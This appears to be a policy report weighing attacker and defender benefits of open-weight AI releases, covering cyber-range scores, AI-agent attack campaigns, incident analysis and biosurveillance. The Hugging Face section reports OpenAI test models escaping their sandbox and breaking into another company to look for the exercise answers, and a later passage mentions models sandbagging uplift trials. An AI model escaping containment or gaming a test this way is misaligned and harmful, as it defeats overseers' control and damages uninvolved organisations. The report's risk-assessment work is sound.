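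Open-weight models have improved since. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models. A model that completes a scenario once may still fail at it most of the time. But GLM-5.3 can also find flaws outside a laboratory. Lambert notes that the research group Epoch AI used it to develop a working exploit for Firefox.

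### What simulated networks leave out

The Last Ones has no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. It also has a built-in route to the end, and the model starts with access to the network, although getting in is often a large part of a real attack.

Alarms limit how often an attacker can retry. If a model succeeds in one attempt in ten, as Kimi K3 did, 20 unmonitored attempts give the attacker an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. If defenders notice half of the failed attempts and respond by shutting the attacker out permanently, each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and a 45 per cent chance of ending in a lockout. The chance of ever succeeding is then 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.45), or about 18 per cent. That is a large reduction for one organisation, but an attacker who tried 200 organisations with the same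 defences could still expect to break into about 36.

The objection about the built-in route is weaker than it was in July. On 1 December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which contained no planted flaw. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind closed models, counting from December, they would match that result between April and July 2027. This projection is rough, because AISI cautions that the lag it measured does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps in closed models' ability.

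Other features of the tests make attackers look weaker than they are. AISI did not tune the open-weight models for its tasks and thinks it therefore slightly underestimated them. Attackers can fine-tune a model, spend more on each target and step in when the model gets stuck.

### Attacks in autumn 2026

Many of the attacks that companies and governments disclosed in autumn 2026 involved ARTEX, a program for testing an organisation's defences. ARTEX's Chinese developers published it as open source in July. The user connects it to an AI model of their choice and sets a goal, and ARTEX uses the model to plan and carry out a break-in.

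Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches in late September and early October (Vehent, 2026, *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*). The breach at Shinhan Bank exposed the details of 25,000 customers. The security company CrowdStrike found some of the attacker's files and concluded that ARTEX, an AI system the attacker used, ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, an open-weight model (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks*). The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6.

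CrowdStrike's evidence shows that the attacker used open-weight models, but not that publishing the weights made the attack possible. CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller. If the reseller was passing on access to DeepSeek's own hosted service, the attacker could have done the same with a closed model. If the reseller was running a downloaded copy, the release contributed to the attack.

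The suspect may be one 26-year-old acting alone, although the personal details CrowdStrike found are unreliable. The files contained no specific plan to make money from the data. If the suspect did act alone, the attack was close to opportunistic. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) warns that such tools reduce the skill an attacker needs.

A more sophisticated attacker, a China-based group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, ran a second campaign in October. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that the group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and planted malicious software at nine. The group used DeepSeek for most of the work, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not confirm. People directed the AI agents and intervened at important points. No government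 or victim had publicly confirmed the account, and CrowdStrike sells software that defends against such attacks.

In one of these break-ins, the agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times the limit for a run in The Last Ones. At the price AISI estimated for DeepSeek V4-Pro, that many tokens would cost roughly $17. Government testers may therefore be giving models far fewer tokens than real attackers use and can easily afford.

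Microsoft disclosed a third campaign on 21 October. A group aligned with the Chinese state, which Microsoft calls Storm-0940, used ARTEX in an attack involving the software company ConnectWise and tried to sign in to the cloud accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases it gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the organisation, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). The public reports name ARTEX but no model, so the role of open weights is unknown.

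On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attack software had become widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API reseller sells access to a hosted model.) The NCSC therefore suspects that open-weight models contributed to the rise, but it does not say how many attacks involved them.

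The NCSC also said that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that standard security practice would have stopped nearly everything it had seen. Attackers gained speed, persistence and lower costs. The agency said these attacks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least for now. Some attacks may exploit unfamiliar weaknesses. According to Bot Mutiny, a Dutch security institute said that an ARTEX attack on its own network in September used two previously unknown flaws and took full control of a machine within 12 minutes.

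Three weeks earlier, the NCSC had given a somewhat calmer account. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies were finding and fixing many more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Both accounts can be true, because attackers can do more damage with old weaknesses before they make much use of newly found ones.

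On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been hitting government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide since at least October. The FBI gave no count of incidents, and *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that it did not identify the groups responsible. That week the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving AI-enabled attack software, but it did not separate attempts from successful break-ins.

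| Attack or warning | Part played by open-weight models |
|---|---|
| South Korean banks, September–October | Established by CrowdStrike, probably through a reseller |
| Vapor Panda, October | Established by CrowdStrike, but the means of access is unknown |
| Storm-0940, October | Unknown |
| Dutch security institute, September | Unknown |
| NCSC statement, 24 November | Suspected in general, not tied to particular attacks |
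| CISA and FBI warnings, December | Unknown |

### Separating the model from everything else

Vehent concludes from the October attacks that companies can no longer stop attackers by closing their accounts, because the attackers used open-weight models. That is true of attackers who run their own copies, and Google has seen a China-linked group do this inside cloud systems the group had broken into. It is less clearly true of the South Korean case, where somebody may have been able to cut off the reseller. Attackers also use products from companies that keep their models closed. Deepwatch describes a suspected Chinese state campaign that paired DeepSeek V4-Pro with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

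Some of the uplift came from ARTEX itself. The code-sharing site GitHub stopped hosting it on 8 October, but The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 publicly visible ARTEX control panels, 90 per cent of which first appeared after that date. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers. Copies of ARTEX will stay in circulation whatever the next AI developer decides, so a reviewer should treat it as part of the baseline. The reviewer should then compare what attackers achieve using ARTEX with the new model and what they achieve using it with DeepSeek v4.1-flash.

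A stronger model may add little to attacks on badly protected organisations, because cheap models are already good enough for them. It would add more where current open-weight models fail, such as writing a complete exploit for a modern browser or getting through a monitored network. Kimi K3's score of 0 out of 41 is therefore a useful baseline. If the next open-weight model scored 20, it would give attackers an ability that practice with ARTEX and DeepSeek had not clearly given them.

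## Threat analysis and incident response

After a successful attack, defenders have to work out how the intruder got in, what they took and whether they are still there. A model that helps with this work, called threat analysis, gives defenders a benefit separate from finding flaws. This use also seems to favour defenders, since sorting a hospital's security alerts is of little use to a criminal. But a developer cannot release only the part of a model that sorts alerts, so a reviewer has to weigh any credit for defensive uses against the uplift the whole model gives attackers.

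### What analysts do with a model

Large organisations often have a security operations centre, a team that watches their systems for signs of attack. Much of its work is sorting alerts. Monitoring software might raise an alert when a nurse's account signs in from abroad, and an analyst has to decide whether the nurse is on holiday or someone has stolen the password. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, notes that employees of a large company can report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails a week. In a random sample from Microsoft, only about 12 per cent were malicious. A model can read each report, look up related activity and suggest which reports analysts should check first.

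If an alert is real, analysts reconstruct the intrusion by putting records from many machines in chronological order. They may also take malicious code apart to find out what it does and where it sends stolen data. Attackers usually disguise the code, so analysts have to decode it first. Analysts also read published reports on other attacks. A model can summarise a report on a ransomware gang, extract the internet addresses the gang used, and search the hospital's own records for them.

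Hosted models are more likely to refuse to help an analyst with malicious code than with a strange sign-in. The analyst has to send the malicious code itself, while the record of a sign-in contains nothing dangerous.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into the systems behind Hugging Face's platform for sharing models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, with the usual safeguards switched off. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

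OpenAI dates the compromise to 11–13 July but did not notice suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July. Hugging Face therefore had to begin its investigation without help from OpenAI, the attacker's owner.

AI helped to detect the intrusion at Hugging Face, which uses a language model to sort security signals and found the break-in through a combination of several signals. But according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), the system misclassified its severity and did not alert the on-call staff, which delayed the response. Two weeks earlier, on 27 June, a monitoring tool at OpenAI had raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In both cases the warning gave little protection because nobody acted on it in time.

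Hugging Face's security staff shut down the component the agents had exploited and cut off the agents' access to the internal network. They then had to make sense of a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) names the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

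The staff switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on the company's own machines. They used it to establish the order of events, list the passwords and keys the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July 2026. Its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reports about 17,600 actions in 6,280 clusters and credits open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, with deciphering most of the disguised code. According to ZenML, this turned up about four times as many stolen secrets as the first search had. The only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to the hacking exercises.

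Hugging Face said the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. That is plausible, because ten people splitting 17,600 actions between them, at one minute per action, would each need 29 hours, or nearly four working days.

### How much credit the case supports

Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, for a defensive task that hosted models had refused. Closed models carried out the attack, so it did not depend on open weights. A clearer example of defender uplift would be hard to find, but the amount of harm GLM-5.2 prevented is difficult to estimate.

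GLM-5.2 did not stop the attack. According to Hugging Face's own timeline, its security team had contained the intrusion before using the model. EconoTimes contrasts this timeline with a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which presented the model as helping to resolve the crisis. The model's analysis could still prevent later harm, because an intruder can return with a key that nobody knows was stolen. But Hugging Face also replaced many passwords and keys as a precaution, including some for systems the agents had not directly accessed, so some of the stolen keys would probably have stopped working even if nobody had identified them.

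Nobody gave the same logs to a second team without AI, or to a hosted model with its refusals relaxed, so the saving from days to hours is the company's own estimate. The accuracy of the GLM-5.2 analysis is easier to check, because OpenAI has records of what its agents did. An outsider with access to both the logs and those records could count what the analysis missed.

If Hugging Face had been in OpenAI's vetted-access programme on 13 July, it might not have needed GLM-5.2. OpenAI added Hugging Face only after the incident, and the company could hardly have joined during the attack. An organisation that has not applied in advance will be in the same position in a future attack.

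Keeping the data in-house was another advantage, because the logs contained working passwords and keys. However, Hugging Face had tried hosted models first, so it was evidently willing to send at least some of this material to another company. The case is therefore weaker evidence about organisations that cannot share their data at all.

The reviewer also has to ask which release to credit. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, less than four weeks before the intrusion. Without it, Hugging Face could have tried an older open-weight model, which might have decoded most of the same material, or almost none of it. The reviewer should credit GLM-5.2 only with the difference between what it decoded and what the older model would have. Hugging Face had no reason to measure that difference during an emergency.

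The company advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, and added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### Whether models investigate as well as they attack

One case cannot show how useful open-weight models are for investigations in general. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested the same models on attack and defence and recorded what each run cost.

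The attack test was Cybench, a set of 39 hacking exercises in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text. The defence test was the first version of Boss of the SOC (BOTS), a competition run by Splunk, whose software analysts use to search logs. In BOTS, the model investigates a defaced website and a ransomware infection at a fictional company. It answers 31 questions worth 10,300 points in total and loses points for each hint it uses. Each model attempted every task three times, usually with a limit of $2.10 per attempt.

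| Model | Weights | Attack exercises solved | Investigation points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 94.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | 86.4% | 73.0% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 86.3% | 87.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 76.2% | 93.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 73.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 9.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 0% | 88.4% |

The last two models did badly on the attack exercises because they refused them. Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and Sol refused 106.

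Kassianik and colleagues then calculated how each model would have scored with a limit of $0.80 per attempt. The larger budget raised Opus 4.8's score on the attack exercises from 55.6 to 74.4 per cent (in a slightly earlier run than the one in the table) and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 76.1 to 86.4 per cent. On the investigations, Opus gained only 2.6 points and DeepSeek nothing. Even doubling DeepSeek's limit to $4.20 raised its investigation score by less than one point.

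Their explanation is that persistence helps in a hacking exercise, because a model that fails can try something else. But in an investigation, a model that has overlooked the important record tends to spend extra money on more searches in the wrong place. Opus 4.8 earned the most points with 603 searches and other tool calls, while DeepSeek V4 Flash made 4,450 and earned far fewer points.

GPT-5.5 is an exception to the pattern, as the larger budget raised its score by 6.9 points on the investigations and only 2.6 on the attack exercises. Opus 4.8 had already earned 91.3 per cent of the investigation points at $0.80, so it had little room to improve. The evidence for a contrast between attack and defence therefore comes mainly from one open-weight model and one closed model, Opus 4.8. If the contrast holds more widely, a reviewer who tests a model on a small budget will underestimate attacker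 uplift more than defender uplift, because attackers gain more from extra spending on the same weights.

The open-weight models also cost more for this work. The whole investigation test cost $28.80 with Opus 4.8, $43.50 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $71.82 with the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro, including paid lookups of internet address owners. These figures exclude the time an analyst would spend checking the answers.

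The investigation scores are also less reliable than they look, because Splunk published the BOTS data years ago and some models seem to remember the answers. Given only the questions, with no logs to search, GPT-5.5 earned 54.9 per cent of the points, Opus 4.8 earned 50.0 per cent and Fable 5 earned 14.6 per cent. Kassianik and colleagues ran this check only on closed models, so it does not show how much of Kimi K3's 87.1 per cent reflects skill at investigating and how much reflects remembered answers, which would not help in a real intrusion.

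Even so, the comparison suggests how to assess a new release. Suppose GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model available when Moonshot published Kimi K3. On these tests, Kimi K3 scored 12.8 percentage points higher on attack and 18.9 higher on investigation. Test scores do not measure harm, so the larger gain on investigation does not show that defenders benefited more than attackers. But a reviewer would know that Kimi K3 improved both abilities beyond what GLM-5.2 already offered.

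### Refusals depend on the material

Hosted models rarely refused the BOTS investigations. Opus 4.8 refused in 2 of 93 attempts, Fable 5 refused in 5, and the GPT models refused in none. Hugging Face had a very different experience with models from the same two Claude families.

The models probably responded differently because they had to read different material. In BOTS, a model answers questions about an old incident by searching logs. Hugging Face was asking for help decoding live attack code, which looks much more like an attacker's work. A low refusal rate on BOTS is therefore good evidence that hosted models can substitute in routine investigation, but weak evidence that they can in analyzing malicious code.

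Verification may remove many of the refusals. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account at the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the attack exercises rose from 9.4 to 87.2 per cent. Kassianik and colleagues do not attribute the whole change to verification, because OpenAI may have altered other things between the two runs. Sol's investigation score fell from 91.4 to 78.8 per cent over the same period. Refusals cannot explain that fall, because there were none in the investigation exercises before verification.

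### Studies of analysts at work

Tests of a model working alone do not show how much it helps a person. For that, the best evidence is Bono's randomised trial at Microsoft, which tested the company's own closed product for sorting reported emails. Bono assigned 167 professional analysts at random to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails:

- 52 analysts worked without AI.
- 56 saw the AI agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it considered malicious at the top of the queue.
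- 59 had the emails in the same order but did not know that an AI had sorted them.

In Microsoft's product, analysts never see the emails that the agent classifies as harmless. Under that arrangement, Bono calculated that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it. Their F1 score, which penalises both missed malicious emails and false alarms, rose from 0.53 to 0.93. About 83 per cent of the gain in speed came from not reviewing the emails the agent had filtered out.

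Those results assume that the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on the 93 emails in the sample. Bono also estimated the effect of a less accurate agent, whose "malicious" verdicts are right 80 per cent of the time and which catches 80 per cent of malicious emails. If a fifth of all emails are malicious, analysts using this agent find 3.1 times as many per minute, but the share of malicious emails they catch does not change significantly.

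Bono also planted some wrong verdicts. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46 per cent of analysts who saw its verdict also missed it, compared with 17 per cent of those working without AI. A model's mistakes can therefore make people less careful, so a reviewer who counts only the time saved will overstate the protection.

Microsoft's product is closed, so its benefits belong in the baseline. A developer who wants similar credit for an open-weight model would need a trial that compares analysts using the model with analysts using a hosted product and with analysts who have no AI.

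*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), by Bono and two colleagues, covers live operations instead of an experiment. Bono cites it as evidence that performance improved where teams used AI. This association is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because well-run teams may be quicker to adopt new tools.

In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent judged 794 alerts by itself, recognising 97.1 per cent of the 475 real attacks and dismissing 73.4 per cent of the 319 false alarms. The paper gives 85–90 per cent and 70–80 per cent as typical figures for experienced analysts, but these come from general operational data, not from analysts judging the same alerts. At the agent's rates, if 50 of 1,000 alerts were real attacks, it would pass on about 49 of them along with 253 false alarms. Analysts would then check about 300 alerts instead of 1,000, but would never see one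 of the attacks.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (September 2026), a field study, followed analysts who used an AI companion in a working security operations centre. It helps show how people fit such a tool into their day, but it cannot show how accurate the tool was or how much time it saved overall, because the analysts chose which alerts to bring to it, nobody independent checked its answers, and the team replaced the underlying model partway through.

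### What a reviewer should measure

A reviewer first needs to know how often hosted models refuse real defensive work. The reviewer could ask several organisations for material from closed incidents, remove personal details and working passwords, and submit it to the main hosted models at each level of access. The results should be reported separately for each task, because the same refusal rate can have different effects. A 5 per cent rate is a small nuisance if the refused requests are routine and an analyst can rephrase them, but it may halt the investigation if those requests include the one file needed to understand the attack.

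Where hosted models do refuse, the reviewer should measure the time from the first application for an exemption to the first useful answer, and include applicants who never got one. An organisation that already has approval does not have to wait during an attack. A self-hosted model also takes preparation, so *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) urged companies to set one up in advance.

The reviewer can best test accuracy on recent incidents that the models cannot have seen in training, with investigators who already know what happened. The reviewer should count missed and false findings separately, and include cases where the model is wrong, to see whether analysts notice.

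Hardware limits who can use the released model. According to FriendliAI's *GLM-5.2-NVFP4*, the full GLM-5.2 takes up 1,507 gigabytes and a compressed version 410. Compression lowered its scores on five general tests by at most 2.2 points, though none of those tests involved security. NVIDIA (2026) published a compressed version on 25 June that anyone may use commercially, and Hugging Face ran that version, which is still far too large for an ordinary office computer. One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a much smaller model, Qwen 3.6 27B, would be good enough for an organisation with little equipment. Another replied that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers could run GLM-5.2. A reviewer should test both suggestions, because they concern the defenders who are least likely to have vetted access.

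With these measurements, the reviewer can estimate how many hours of analysts' work the release would save. Suppose a region has 50 incidents a year that involve malicious code, and each takes 40 hours to analyse by hand or 8 with a capable model. If 30 of the incidents happen at organisations that already have a hosted model that will do the work, and another 12 at organisations that cannot run the released model, the release saves 32 hours on each of the other 8, or 256 hours a year. A developer who counted all 50 incidents might claim 1,600 hours.

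Assessors still have to convert those hours into harm prevented, and some hours prevent more harm than others. Saving an hour while the intruder is copying patient records may keep thousands of them private, but an hour saved on the report a month later mostly saves the hospital wages, which is no reason to lower the risk estimate.

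## Biosurveillance and biological misuse

A reviewer also has to consider biology, where the worst harm is greater than in computer security and the defensive uses are less familiar. Most of these uses fall under biosurveillance, the detection and tracking of disease outbreaks from sequence data, clinical data or public reports. US guidance has paid biosurveillance little attention. NTIA left it out of its 2024 list of the public-safety benefits of open weights, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute made considering it optional.

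AI could help health agencies recognise unusual genetic sequences, notice early reports of an outbreak, or forecast how a virus will change. Each task needs a different kind of model.

### Unusual sequences in wastewater

Infected people often shed a virus into the sewers, whether or not they see a doctor. A laboratory can extract the genetic material from a wastewater sample and sequence it as millions of short fragments, called reads. Metagenomic sequencing covers everything in the sample, so it can pick up a virus nobody was looking for, but that virus is hard to recognise among reads from tens of thousands of species.

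*METAGENE-1* (Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-weight model for biosurveillance. The model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on more than 1.5 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA and RNA, most of them from American wastewater. It predicts the next piece of a genetic sequence much as a language model predicts the next word. Reads, the fragments of sequence that a sequencing machine produces, are usually identified by looking them up in a database of known organisms. Kraken 2, a standard program that does this, found no match for 41 per cent of the reads in the training data, which is the main reason to hope that a trained model could add something.

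The team tested whether METAGENE-1 could tell reads of human viruses from other reads. They fine-tuned it and four older genomic models on 1,600 labelled reads from each of four sequencing batches, then tested the models on 2,000 more from each batch. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, METAGENE-1 averaged 93.0 and the best older model averaged 87.9.

This test could not show that METAGENE-1 finds viruses that simpler methods miss, because those methods determined which answers counted as correct. Liu and colleagues labelled a read as a human virus only if Kraken 2 matched it to one and the read also aligned with a known viral genome.

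A score of 93 may also be too low for routine use. If half the test reads came from human viruses and the model made mistakes equally often on those and the other reads, that score means it misclassified about 3.5 per cent of all the reads. CASPER, a wastewater-sequencing network, typically collects about a billion pairs of reads per sample. At that error rate, METAGENE-1 would wrongly flag about 35 million pairs. A stricter threshold would cut the false alarms, but the model would then miss more real viruses.

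In another experiment, the team flagged any sequence that METAGENE-1 predicted badly. This separated wastewater reads from human, mouse and random sequences with F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.94. Spotting a new virus would be much harder, because even an engineered virus would probably consist mostly of natural viral sequence. The wastewater reads also came from the model's own training data, which made them easier to predict. Liu and colleagues present this as an early study. *GENEB* (2026), which covers 40 genomic models including METAGENE-1, argues that such models are hard to compare. A five-point lead on a test designed by the model's own developers is therefore weak evidence.

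The Nucleic Acid Observatory, now SecureBio Detection, collected the wastewater data for METAGENE-1 but uses other methods to watch for outbreaks. By its own account, its work with CASPER includes automatic alerts for known pathogens and "chimera detection", which flags reads with signs of genetic engineering. In March 2026 SecureBio reported that it had cut the running time of part of its chimera detection from hours to a few minutes. Another of its tools extends a short suspicious sequence to reconstruct the genome around it, according to *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026), which tests a different genomic model, Evo 2, on this kind of data.

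For now, METAGENE-1 deserves very little credit for its defensive uses. More credit could be justified if researchers showed that it finds dangerous sequences among the reads that Kraken 2 cannot identify.

Liu and colleagues judged that METAGENE-1 posed minimal risk, mainly because it would be of little use to attackers, so they did not need to show much defensive benefit to justify publishing it. The model works on short fragments, which makes it poorly suited to designing whole genomes, and it accepts only genetic sequences, so users cannot give it complicated instructions. Other groups had also already published genomic models of similar size. Liu and colleagues expected open release to help research on pathogen monitoring, but did not estimate by how much. For larger models of this type, they want a thorough safety evaluation before any open release.

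Publishing a detector lets an attacker keep changing a sequence until the detector no longer flags it. The observatory therefore withheld the details of its chimera detector when it first described the method.

### Early reports of outbreaks

Health agencies also look for outbreaks in news stories, official announcements and social media. Software was doing this long before modern language models. The automated system HealthMap has monitored online news since 2006, and *AI-driven epidemic intelligence* credits the company BlueDot with detecting the first COVID-19 outbreak before public health agencies raised the alarm. A marginal risk assessment should therefore include these older tools in the baseline against which it measures an open model's defensive benefits.

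Public bodies have adopted AI for this task. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which collects public information about health threats. EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security* reports that more than 110 countries and about 30 organisations use it. Version 2.0, launched in October 2025, added AI features. WHO is also developing better ways to extract figures such as case counts from web pages, images and PDF files, partly by using large language models. In the United States, an AI program at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was processing roughly 8,000 news articles a day, according to Nextgov's *The CDC placed early bets on AI* (2025).

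This adoption counts as a benefit of an open-weight release only if the agencies use open-weight models and could not do the work as well without them. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced public health surveillance* describes EPIWATCH, an outbreak-monitoring system from the University of New South Wales that uses language models built on OpenAI's hosted service. For news articles, a hosted model is a good substitute for an open-weight one, because the articles are already public and the agency has no need to keep them in-house. Older open-weight models can also easily sort and summarise news, so a new one would add little.

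Open weights matter more when the information is private. A hospital could run a model on its own computers to search patient records for clusters of unusual symptoms. To count this as a defensive benefit, a developer should be able to name hospitals that do it and show that those hospitals notice outbreaks sooner.

In *Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics*, researchers had models judge the likelihood, size and severity of conjunctivitis outbreaks from social media posts, beginning with artificial posts whose correct answers they knew. This tests whether a model interprets a post correctly, but an agency also needs to know whether the posts reflect real illness. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from people's searches, looked promising at first but later greatly overestimated them, partly because media coverage changed what people searched for.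 A language model applied to social media posts could also overestimate illness after a frightening news story.

### Variants that escape immunity

Some mutations help viruses evade the antibodies people have from vaccination or earlier infection. Vaccine makers want to know about these "escape" mutations before they spread.

*Learning from prepandemic data to forecast viral escape* (Thadani, Gurev and colleagues, 2023) introduced EVEscape, a system that forecasts which mutations could help a virus escape immunity. It uses a deep learning model to estimate which mutations would leave the virus able to function, and combines this with other information about whether they would help it avoid antibodies. Its main advantage is that it can make forecasts earlier than laboratory methods, which need antibodies from people who have already developed immunity, and other computer methods, which rely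 heavily on which strains are already spreading.

EVEscape's forecasts did better than early laboratory work. *Computationally designed proteins mimic antibody immune evasion in viral evolution* examined the mutations that EVEscape ranked in its top 5 per cent using only data from before the COVID-19 pandemic. Of these, 33 per cent later appeared in more than 1,000 viral strains, compared with 15 per cent of those predicted by the earliest experiments. Updating the computer models with data up to July 2022 raised their rate to 39 per cent (85 of 218 predicted mutations), while adding 20 more laboratory studies left the experimental rate at about 15 per cent.

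The evidence that EVEscape outperforms an existing method is therefore much stronger than the equivalent evidence for METAGENE-1. Still, two-thirds of EVEscape's original predictions had not become common, and the percentages do not show how many important mutations it missed. Its advantage probably shrinks as a pandemic goes on, because scientists can then track which strains are growing.

Defenders can use EVEscape's forecasts to test vaccines against likely future variants, and the later team designed proteins that imitate such variants for this purpose. An attacker could use the same forecasts for ideas on how to make a virus harder to stop. To act on them, the attacker would have to produce a working virus, and defenders would have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine. EVEscape would mostly help attackers who already have advanced laboratory skills. Before crediting such a tool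 with protection, a reviewer should look for evidence that a health agency or manufacturer changed a vaccine because of its forecasts.

### What attackers gain

Much of the concern about biological misuse is that general language models could coach someone through laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the separate safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants attempted harmless tasks that together represented the main steps in producing a virus.

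Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 who had the internet but no AI (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. People with AI also tended to get further through each task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

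The trial found no significant difference, but it could have missed a large one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results across tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the models could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

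The trial also left out obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the steps. The participants were novices, so the results provide little evidence about trained biologists. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) considers trials with experts the most relevant to risk, but notes that they are not standardised.

The gains are larger on written questions. In a March 2026 study cited in Zhang's taxonomy of attackers, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley had novices answer biosecurity questions using either several leading models or ordinary internet search. Those with models were about four times as accurate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds the same pattern more generally, with large gains in information, substantial gains in design work, and low and uncertain gains across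 the whole process of making a weapon. It also warns that a model might recognise an uplift trial and perform below its real ability.

The laboratory trial used only closed models, but open-weight models have since caught up with them. CAISI judged the open-weight GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025 and is newer than any model the participants used. The trial is therefore better evidence about the baseline than about what the next open-weight model would add.

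Tests of GLM-5.2 give some reason for concern. According to The Next Web, SaferAI found that it was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and cyber tasks, and that it refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. CAISI found that it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the models answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. Since users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, its refusal rate matters less than how accurate and useful its answers are.

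Some developers compare a new model's biological abilities with those of models that people can already download. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Code World Model performed no better on biology and chemistry tests than open-weight models of similar ability, such as gpt-oss-120b, and Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add catastrophic risk. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the start-up Reflection AI, compares Beam with the open-weight Kimi K3 in a planning exercise with 20 human participants. The company concluded that Beam gave novices no material uplift, though 20 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

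Comparing each new model only with the latest existing one can also hide a gradual rise in risk. If ten successive releases each made attackers 5 per cent more capable, no single release would look alarming, but together they would make attackers 63 per cent more capable. Also comparing each new model with an older, fixed baseline would help reveal this cumulative rise.

### Why the argument from cyber defence transfers poorly

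Biology has no equivalent of a software patch. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, it can send the fix to every user at almost no cost, and the fix removes the flaw from each browser that installs it. A new vaccine takes months or longer to develop. Factories then have to make each dose and health workers must give it, and the virus may change in the meantime.

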